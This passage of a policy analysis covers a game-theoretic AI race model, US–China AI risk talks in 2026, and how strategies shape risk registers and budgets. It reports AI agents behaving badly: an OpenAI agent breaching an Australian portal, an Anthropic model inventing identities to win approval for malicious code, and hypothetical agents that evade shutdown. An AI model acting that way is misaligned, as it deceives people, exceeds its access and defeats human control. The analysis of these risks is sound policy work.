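- Capability, *c*, which chance sets for each team somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.
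- Safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, which each team chooses. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without disaster if that team wins.
- The score, *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Enmity, *e*, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At full enmity, a rival's triumph is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do, an outcome known as a Nash equilibrium.

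When two teams don't know their own or each other's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the risk of disaster also rises in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

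Knowledge changes the choice. A team that knows only its own capability sets safety at *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so a weak team gambles. When both capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin, Δ. The leader sets safety at Δ/*e*, again up to 1, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the follower to cut corners and overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

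| *µ* | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk, and in most cases it reduces it a great deal. The effect of information is more complicated than the paper's abstract implies. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rival's, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. But once teams know their own strength, learning the rival's can reduce the risk. In the second row, for example, it drops from 56 to 42 percent.

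Governments spend heavily on this kind of knowledge, and NSPM-11 orders the intelligence director to collect more of it. In the model, good intelligence makes a leader more careful when it reveals a wide margin and more reckless when the margin is narrow. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider false beliefs, but their formula suggests how much more risk a leader would accept if the threat were exaggerated. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.8 would accept a 20 percent chance of disaster, but would accept 80 percent if its agencies wrongly reported a margin of 0.2.

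### What the model leaves out

The percentages are only illustrative, because real states break nearly every assumption behind them. Each team's capability is random in the model, whereas governments buy chips, steal designs and deny equipment to their rivals. The teams choose their safety level once, while states can watch each other for years, negotiate, inspect or commit sabotage. Treating the United States as one team is also a simplification, because American companies race one another.

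Some of these differences make reality safer than the model. Precautions don't always cause delays, for example, since an army will adopt a reliable system sooner than one its soldiers distrust. Other differences make reality more dangerous. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a company in third place could also lose control of what it builds.

Enmity may also exceed 1, a case the paper sets aside. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Language that presents a Chinese lead as the end of freedom pushes readers towards that view, and in the model, leaders who hold it take the greatest risks.

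### Critics of the race and its defenders

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual AI race from those of talking about one. It warns that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and it looks for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum reads much like what the paper warned about.

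Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical in a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the story is dangerous because China might respond to it by starting to race.

Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor would mislead even if China were trying to win, because AI has no finish line and a lead is soon lost. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The model's success still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines,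 but those leads depend more on factories and tacit skill than on ideas.

Defenders of competition can answer part of this criticism well. A rivalry can matter without a finishing line, and few people would tell a government to ignore a hostile army's progress because it will never be complete. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and treats both as real. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else. The prospect of self-improving AI also strengthens the case that a lead could last.

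An argument for competing in AI does not by itself justify a crash programme. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, distinguishes the pursuit of general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence, which they consider self-defeating. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that supporters of such a race would have to show that it remains America's best bet "even if it triggers an adversarial counter-reaction". American strategies call for leadership without comparing a race with the alternatives in this way.

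### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The best argument for competing starts from the premise that advanced AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country well ahead could give up some of its lead to make its systems safe, which would be too risky with a rival close behind. The leading country could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

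The Oxford model supports the first step. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. But safety is also inversely proportional to enmity, so halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. A country therefore gains no safety if it doubles its lead in a way that also doubles enmity on both sides.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires China to stand by while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated in a conflict whose harm Americans could bear. An American monopoly might also help a dictator in the United States. The plan assumes that the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

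The length of the lead also matters. If a rival catches up in four months, as DeepSeek did with o1, the leader has at most four months to use for alignment research, which may need years. Accelerating doesn't necessarily help, because the leader would also need the results of that research sooner.

The argument is better when applied to slowing the rival. Chip controls of the kind Amodei supports could widen the lead without shortening the time left for safety work. But they carry the risk, described by Rhodium Group, that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere. Their value depends on whether the months gained outweigh the hostility they cause, and nobody has measured either with much confidence.

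The argument then depends on whether a leading government would slow down. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to speed up. The U.S. government's decisions in 2026 to hold back some frontier models are the best evidence that one would slow down, because each decision gave up a little of the American lead.

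## US–China talks on shared AI dangers

While the U.S. government was restricting China's access to advanced chips, it was also talking to Beijing about the dangers AI might pose to both countries. The talks test whether a government that calls AI a race can act with its rival on a danger they share. By early December 2026, they had produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a dialogue between officials and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither country had accepted a limit on the AI it builds.

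| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold official talks | Separate statements |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views | Separate statements |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Separate statements with nearly the same sentence |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to resume official talks | Chinese Foreign Ministry statement |
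| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | AI dialogue and incident channel | Separate statements that differ slightly |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Reported understanding on military AI | Only a general Chinese call for human control |

### Geneva and the nuclear promise

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold the talks, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two Chinese scholars, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Keeping the genie bottled*, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". But it led to no joint statement, shared project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In their accounts of the meeting, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US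 and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link the failure to the make-up of the delegations and want future teams to pair senior officials with technical experts.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had not endorsed the Seoul summit's plan for military AI, which included the same idea, so the talks may have shifted China's position slightly. The promise was easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It also covers only the decision, so a president could order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and still keep the promise. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries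 to find red lines both can accept.

### Mythos and the return to talks

The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. However, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, the two sides signed nothing on AI.

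Powerful hacking models strengthened the case for talking to China and for keeping such models out of its hands. Claude Mythos had drawn senators' attention to AI hacking a month before the visit. Criminals with such a model could attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American hospital, so both governments have something to discuss. But Mythos is linked to the talks mostly by timing, and the clearest official response to its successor was to restrict it. In July the administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

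Some officials were also thinking about AI that escapes control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) cites an April Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort within the administration to monitor risks from "runaway systems to catastrophic misuse". The intelligence agencies had described a narrower range of dangers in their threat assessment a month earlier.

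The three had just visited Shanghai and Beijing as private researchers to argue that loss of control over AI threatens both countries. One was Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report. Another, Steven Kelly, presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, adapted from how intelligence agencies watch for signs of a coming attack. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, although people who make such a trip probably hope for that result.

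Incidents over the summer made the dangers of AI harder to dismiss. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. During a British test, an Anthropic model invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) links these incidents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic to the calls for stricter regulation before the September summit.

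### The president's new name for AI

By September Trump was calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he disliked the word "artificial". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasts his use with the phrase's original meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, which may not exist for years, while the administration uses it for all AI, including chatbots that draft letters.

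A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China is therefore not evidence that the White House expects machines to surpass people soon. The new name also makes official statements harder to interpret. An official who says that SI must not act alone could mean a hypothetical system that nobody can control or a drone already in service.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

American and Chinese economic officials met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit of 24 and 25 September produced the most substantial agreement so far, and each government published its own version of it.

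The White House wrote that the countries had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI [super intelligence]", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI" and gave the date of the next exchange as "in November 2026". Both texts include a bilateral channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not support this claim, since it names the new body the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

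Officials disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments". He may have meant that the leaders added nothing to what their staff had prepared. American officials had already announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

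The channel could be useful in a case like the Australian one. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power network without being instructed to. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt message from Washington could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers shut the agent out. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to send it.

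Neither side has defined an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. Washington would also have to learn of an incident before it could report one, so the channel will be slow if companies take months to tell either government. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent breached the Australian portal in June, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September.

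### The spoken agreement in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit that day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

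Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

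Bessent also gave two versions of it in the same sentence. One covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of a single target. In the other, he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow machines to carry out small attacks on their own. Only a written text could settle which he meant, and China has not confirmed either version.

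### Strategies and directives that stayed the same

The language of the talks differs sharply from the language of American documents from the same year. In January Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put speed ahead of alignment, and the defence strategy mentioned AI only as a way to make more weapons. Trump signed NSPM-11 three weeks after he left Beijing, but none of its main orders concerns the talks. In August, three months after the two presidents decided to discuss AI's risks, the White House science office praised agreed limits on other weapons but did not list AI among its examples.

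The administration does not appear to have revised any of these documents because of the talks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons matters most for the Shenzhen understanding. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person's involvement in every decision. NSPM-11 had already ordered an update to the directive, which the Pentagon may not have finished. Eleven days after Shenzhen, the department set deadlines for its new Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is compatible with Bessent's narrower version of the understanding, because commanders could still approve every major operation themselves. Under the broader version, the Pentagon would have to tighten its rules.

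### Whether fear has begun to limit the rivalry

The hopeful interpretation is that both governments now fear AI's dangers more than they fear each other. Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews, and then agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to a channel for AI incidents. Xi told him in September that the two countries might compete on AI but could "cooperate even more", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi mentioned both misuse and human control, concerns similar to those attributed to Bessent's team.

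Scientists and policy specialists from the two countries helped prepare for these talks. They have met privately for several years to discuss loss of control over AI, AI-enabled hacking and biological risks, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. They have also worked on shared terms and on confidence-building measures, small steps that help rivals predict each other's behaviour. Years of private meetings have little propaganda value, which suggests that propaganda was not the participants' only aim.

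However, private experts do not set policy, and the official agreements have required both governments to give up very little. An incident channel makes the rivalry safer but does not reduce it. If either government agreed with the other to forgo something useful, such as a model, a weapon or a chip sale, that would be evidence that fear was limiting the race. The U.S. government has held back some models, but it did so on its own, and in the July case it was responding to a hack linked to China.

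### Suspicion on both sides

A more cynical interpretation is that each government talks about safety to slow the other down. Some Chinese scholars suspect that American warnings are a pretext for holding back China's development, and they point to the chip controls as proof. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion by arguing that China must not become the dominant AI power, even as he called for cooperation with it.

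American suspicion of China starts with alleged theft. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of American companies' best models, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials who believe the allegation may hear Xi's advice that the two countries "not guard against each other" as a request for chips and looser security.

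Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should look at easing chip export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, warns in the same article that publicly blaming China's progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. If Washington did ease controls in exchange for a pact, China could keep the chips and later abandon the safety rules.

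Trump thought that fear of AI helped China, while Chinese officials thought it helped America. This mutual suspicion does not fit a purely tactical explanation very well, because if each side believed that safety talk favoured the other, neither had a tactical reason to start a dialogue about it.

### Talking while racing

The record suggests that talks and competition are going on together. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent saw no conflict, arguing that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

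The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a precedent for US–China talks on AI. The Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the 1980s, but the hotline was still worth having because a misunderstanding could have started a war neither side wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander favour similarly modest aims for AI. They want technical experts to compare practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. That would protect the talks from the disputes most likely to end them, but it would also prevent a deal over chips or the pace of development.

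The comparison with arms control is limited because arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened each other, whereas AI also brings threats from non-state groups and misaligned systems, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out. In the United States, competing private companies lead AI development, so American negotiators could describe only what those companies disclose, and could promise restraint only if the government were willing to impose it on them.

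Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written list of the incidents each country must report would be a modest outcome, but it would require Washington to tell its main rival when an American company had lost control of a model.

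## How strategies and reports affect risk registers, budgets and intelligence priorities

Governments keep risk registers, which list the domestic incidents they must prepare for. A danger can be listed only if it is described precisely enough for someone to estimate its likelihood and the harm it would do. Security strategies seldom describe AI that precisely. Their content reaches budgets and intelligence agencies only through later documents, some of which came after a strategy without resulting from it.

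### From a sentence to the 2028 research budget

The best-documented example is the 2025 US security strategy's influence on the White House's August 2026 science strategy. The influence is certain because the CHIPS and Science Act requires the science strategy as a companion document, and the science strategy quotes the security strategy's sentence about American technology and standards leading the world. The quotation appears beside a list of technologies that could transform security, with AI at the top.

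The link to the budget is weaker. The White House describes the science strategy as consistent with the research budget memorandum for fiscal year 2028, which science adviser Michael Kratsios and budget director Russell Vought had signed on 21 July. The memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), tells agencies that it carries out the recommendations of a report on American science, but it does not cite the security strategy.

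AI was also a high priority in the research budget before that strategy came out. In September 2025, more than two months earlier, AI and quantum computing topped the research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Kratsios and Vought also sent the memorandum that set those priorities. The Genesis Mission, the main AI programme in the 2028 guidance, began in November 2025. Most likely, the budget officials and the strategy's drafters already agreed about AI.

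The guidance also shows how much a priority can change between a strategy and a budget. The security strategy calls for an American lead in AI, but Kratsios and Vought do not want agencies "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". They want agencies to use AI as a scientific instrument to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Their priorities in mathematics and computer science include cryptography and algorithms, but not the "interpretability and control" of AI models, which the science strategy lists.

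An agency could still ask for money for research on controlling AI. Kratsios and Vought favour research that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own, and this work partly fits that description because if one company paid for it, its competitors would benefit too.

Agencies must take the guidance into account in their budget requests, but the guidance sets no amount for AI. The largest research agencies also had until 19 October to submit action plans on how they fund science, such as through longer grants and more prizes. Congress then decides the budget for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October 2027. That is almost 22 months after the security strategy appeared, a very long delay for frontier AI.

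### What the public can see of intelligence priorities

Intelligence agencies can change their priorities faster than governments can change research budgets, but they mostly do so in secret. The director of national intelligence ranks subjects for collection in a classified document, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework.

Two public clues suggest that strategies affect intelligence priorities. Tulsi Gabbard told senators that the 2026 threat assessment followed the president's priorities, which is direct testimony that a strategy shaped an intelligence report. NSPM-11 also orders the collection of intelligence on threatening foreign AI. Neither shows whether any analyst moved to a new task.

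The next threat assessment, due on 1 February 2027, will be the first since that order. More detail on foreign AI laboratories would suggest that intelligence collection had changed, and any discussion of accidents in those laboratories would suggest that officials had interpreted the order broadly.

### How Britain scores an emergency

An entry in Britain's risk assessment needs a scenario, a likelihood, an impact score and an owner. The scenario is the "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of an event once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The owner is the department that deals with the subject day to day. It leads the planning and estimates the scores, which outside experts then challenge. The table shows some of the bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

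| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials estimate likelihood over the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for accidents and natural hazards. They also score harm to essential services, the environment, security and other areas, then combine these scores into a single impact score.

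Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to write ransomware that locks patient records at forty hospitals for two weeks. Analysts assess the gang's intent and capability and the hospitals' vulnerability, and estimate an 8 percent chance of such an attack within two years, 120 deaths from delayed treatment and a cost of £600 million. The likelihood scores 4, and deaths and cost each score 3. If the other impact measures also average 3, the attack's overall impact score is 3. The health department is responsible for the risk.

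These invented figures would rank the attack equally with real entries the government added in July 2026 for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives each a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, with up to 200 deaths.

AI affects the hospital entry only by changing its numbers. If the chance of an attack were 4 percent without AI, AI's help would raise the likelihood score from 3 to 4. If the chance were already 8 percent and AI doubled it to 16, the score would stay the same because the scoring bands are wide.

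### Scoring a rival's lead and a loss of control

The same four questions produce very different answers for the dangers that appear in security strategies.

| Question | A rival leads in AI | AI-assisted attack on hospitals | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens? | No single event | Ransomware locks patient records | An AI agent spreads through hospital networks and evades shutdown |
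| How likely is it? | Nothing to estimate | An estimate from intent, capability and vulnerability | Little evidence for any figure |
| How much harm? | Depends on what the rival does | 120 deaths and £600 million | From a similar level to far worse |
| Who owns it? | No obvious department | Health department | Perhaps the science department |

"A rival leads in AI" describes a condition rather than an event that emergency services could respond to. To score it as a risk, officials would have to choose something the rival might do with its lead, such as disabling the power grid.

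Officials could write a scenario for loss of control over AI, but would struggle to estimate its likelihood. They could start with the British method for malicious acts, which weighs capability, intent and vulnerability. These correspond closely to ability, tendency and access, the International AI Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control. Testers can measure a model's abilities and inspect its access, but its tendencies are harder to judge if it can recognise a test.

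It would also be hard to choose a time period for scoring a runaway AI system, because the register assesses malicious risks over two years and non-malicious risks over five, and such a system doesn't fit neatly into either category. A 3 percent chance over two years scores 3 for likelihood. If the danger stays constant, the chance over five years is about 7 percent, which scores 4.

Another limitation is that the fatality scale stops at 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everyone. This matters little for planning hospital beds and water deliveries, but a minister comparing dangers on the chart would not see why some researchers worry more about AI than about floods.

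### Where British officials put AI

Until 2020, Britain's public National Risk Register, which draws on the classified National Security Risk Assessment, covered both sudden emergencies and "chronic" risks, long-running problems such as climate change that gradually weaken the country. The government then limited it to sudden emergencies to make it more useful to planners. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the plan for a new process to assess chronic risks came from a security review, the 2023 Integrated Review Refresh. Outsiders, including the Royal Academy of Engineering and a House of Lords inquiry, also helped to change how Britain assesses risk.

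There is no similar evidence that a security review put AI on the list. The January 2025 register named AI as a chronic risk five months before that year's National Security Strategy. The new process led to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Its AI chapter cites the strategy on AI's opportunities and its "serious and novel security risks", but the strategy was only two weeks old by then, so it probably had little effect on the chapter's content.

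The analysis covers 26 chronic risks but gives none of them a likelihood score, on the grounds that such scores work poorly for lasting problems. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Unlike the usual competition framing, it also treats an AI arms race as a danger, because a race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

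The chapter does not name loss of control. It cites the Government Office for Science's 2023 paper on frontier AI, which covers the subject, but only as a source on what AI systems can do.

In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, received a written question about whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the science department's own AI risk register includes them, but he did not commit to including them in the national one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published in July, still classes AI as a chronic risk.

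The division makes some sense. The science department runs the AI Security Institute and deals with the companies that build the models, so it is well placed to help prevent a loss of control. But police forces, councils and hospitals would have to cope with the effects, and they base their plans on the national assessment and register.

AI can still influence the national scores indirectly, because departments that own a risk must provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". This works well for misuse, where AI strengthens an attacker already on the list, as in the hospital example, but less well when an AI system causes the emergency.

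Britain also prepares for effects that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power or water. A hospital with generators and paper records would cope better with a runaway AI agent even if nobody had planned for one. These preparations would limit the damage from the agent but would not help anyone stop it.

Organisations can rank risks differently from the national register. NHS England takes guidance from that register but, after considering its existing preparations, ranks a cyber incident above a pandemic on its own registers, according to HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026). NHS England's *Risk management* explains that it recently added the risk of an "innovation freeze" to its list. Hospitals could get too little AI if NHS England cannot meet new rules for medical devices that use AI.

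### The American register

The United States has tried to connect risk scores to spending more directly. In March 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order on state and local preparedness that gave his national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register. The register was meant to quantify natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure, and the results were meant to inform the intelligence agencies, the federal budget, and investment by states and companies.

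The deadline fell on 13 November 2025. It is unclear whether officials finished the register, and they may have kept it classified. The White House's August 2026 science strategy discusses national resilience at length and calls for "risk-informed" priorities for modernising infrastructure, but does not mention a register. If one exists, it has not become a standard reference in public policy the way Britain's has.

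The order's wording would also make some AI dangers hard to include. For example, a power failure caused by an AI agent that misread its instructions would be neither natural nor malicious. The 2022 act that led to RAND's assessment covered accidental threats from new technology, but RAND did not assign AI risk a probability that a budget official could use.

### Pandemic influenza and the wrong plan

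A country can be unprepared for a danger even when its risk register gives that danger a clear scenario, a high score and an owner. British assessments ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks for more than a decade before 2020. This led to practical measures such as stockpiling antiviral drugs and protective equipment, but officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air.

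The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had identified the right kind of danger but planned for it too narrowly. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It concentrated on coping with widespread illness and death, and paid far too little attention to stopping a virus from spreading.

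Governments could leave a gap in their plans if they treat AI only as a tool for faster hacking. A plan for hacking helps organisations defend their networks and restore their data. But if a developer lost control of a model in its own data centre, the government would first need the authority to order a shutdown and a way to check that it had worked.

The comparison is limited because influenza planners could study four pandemics since 1918, while AI planners have no catastrophe to study. The lack of a precedent makes detailed preparations for any one AI scenario harder to justify. It also makes relying on a single scenario riskier, since influenza planners chose one that was too narrow even with a century of evidence.

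Britain's risk registers ranked pandemics highly before Covid-19, but the government did much more to prepare for them afterwards. The main change was that more than 200,000 people in Britain had died. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and that the government has held its largest national pandemic exercise. The government also gave the Cabinet Office an explicit leading role in emergencies that affect the whole country. Defence Online (2026) puts the funding at about £1 billion for health protection and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. The 2026 register gives a future pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years and the highest impact score.

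### Incidents that changed the register

Smaller incidents have also changed the British register, as officials openly acknowledge. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The January 2025 register mentioned the outage in its foreword, and the 2026 edition has a new entry for "digital resilience failure" that draws on it. The government also used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise its entry on a national power failure. Both incidents gave officials evidence of how a failure spreads, which a statement in a strategy cannot provide.

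It is harder to show that registers shape security strategies in return. The 2023 register's foreword mentioned AI's risks two years before the 2025 strategy did, but the 2021 Integrated Review had already discussed AI. Officials who work on these documents share intelligence and often advise the same ministers, so similar passages may come from the same source.

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026 could lead to an AI entry in the British risk register, as the CrowdStrike outage led to one on computer failures. The breach gives planners a real event on which to base a scenario. The CrowdStrike entry took two years to appear, and at that pace one based on the Australian breach would appear in mid-2028.

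## What public documents reveal about what governments believe

The British science department's risk register names loss of control over AI, but Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not. Someone who read only the *Analysis* might conclude that British officials dismissed the danger, which would be wrong about at least one department. Most security strategies also leave out loss of control, so their readers can easily make the same mistake.

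### Reasons for leaving a danger out

Officials may omit catastrophic AI risk because they don't believe in it. The table lists six other reasons and where a reader might find evidence of each.

| Reason | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | NSPM-11 has a classified annex | Later declassification |
| Fear of alarming the public | Hard to document, since officials would not announce it | Private briefings, emergency exercises |
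| Bargaining between departments | A call to lead in AI meets fewer objections than a warning of extinction | Drafts and memoirs |
| Narrow remit | American threat assessments focus on foreign dangers | Other departments' documents |
| Early drafting | Japan's cabinet approved its strategy 16 days after ChatGPT's release | The next edition |
| Political preference | The 2026 American threat assessment followed the president's priorities | Editions under another president |

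Governments clearly omit some things for reasons other than ignorance or disbelief. CSIS was surprised that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy never mentions the all-volunteer force or the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting drive, though the Pentagon's leaders obviously knew about both. According to Defense One's *Men lie, strategies lie—numbers don’t* (2026), DOGE arguably had the largest effect of anything that year on the Pentagon's future resources.

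### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much an omission should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government is seriously worried about catastrophic AI risk. Suppose also that a worried government would leave the subject out of its strategy 70 percent of the time, and an unworried one 95 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

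Now imagine 200 such governments, half of them worried:

1. Of the 100 worried governments, 70 say nothing and 30 mention the risk.
2. Of the 100 unworried governments, 95 say nothing and 5 mention it.
3. In total, 165 say nothing. Since 70 of them are worried, the chance that a silent government is worried is 70/165, or 42 percent.
4. Only 35 mention the risk, and 30 of them are worried, so the chance for a government that mentions it is 30/35, or 86 percent.

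Silence therefore lowers the reader's estimate by about 8 points, while an explicit mention raises it by about 36. A mention is much stronger evidence because both kinds of government are usually silent, but a worried government is six times as likely as an unworried one to make one.

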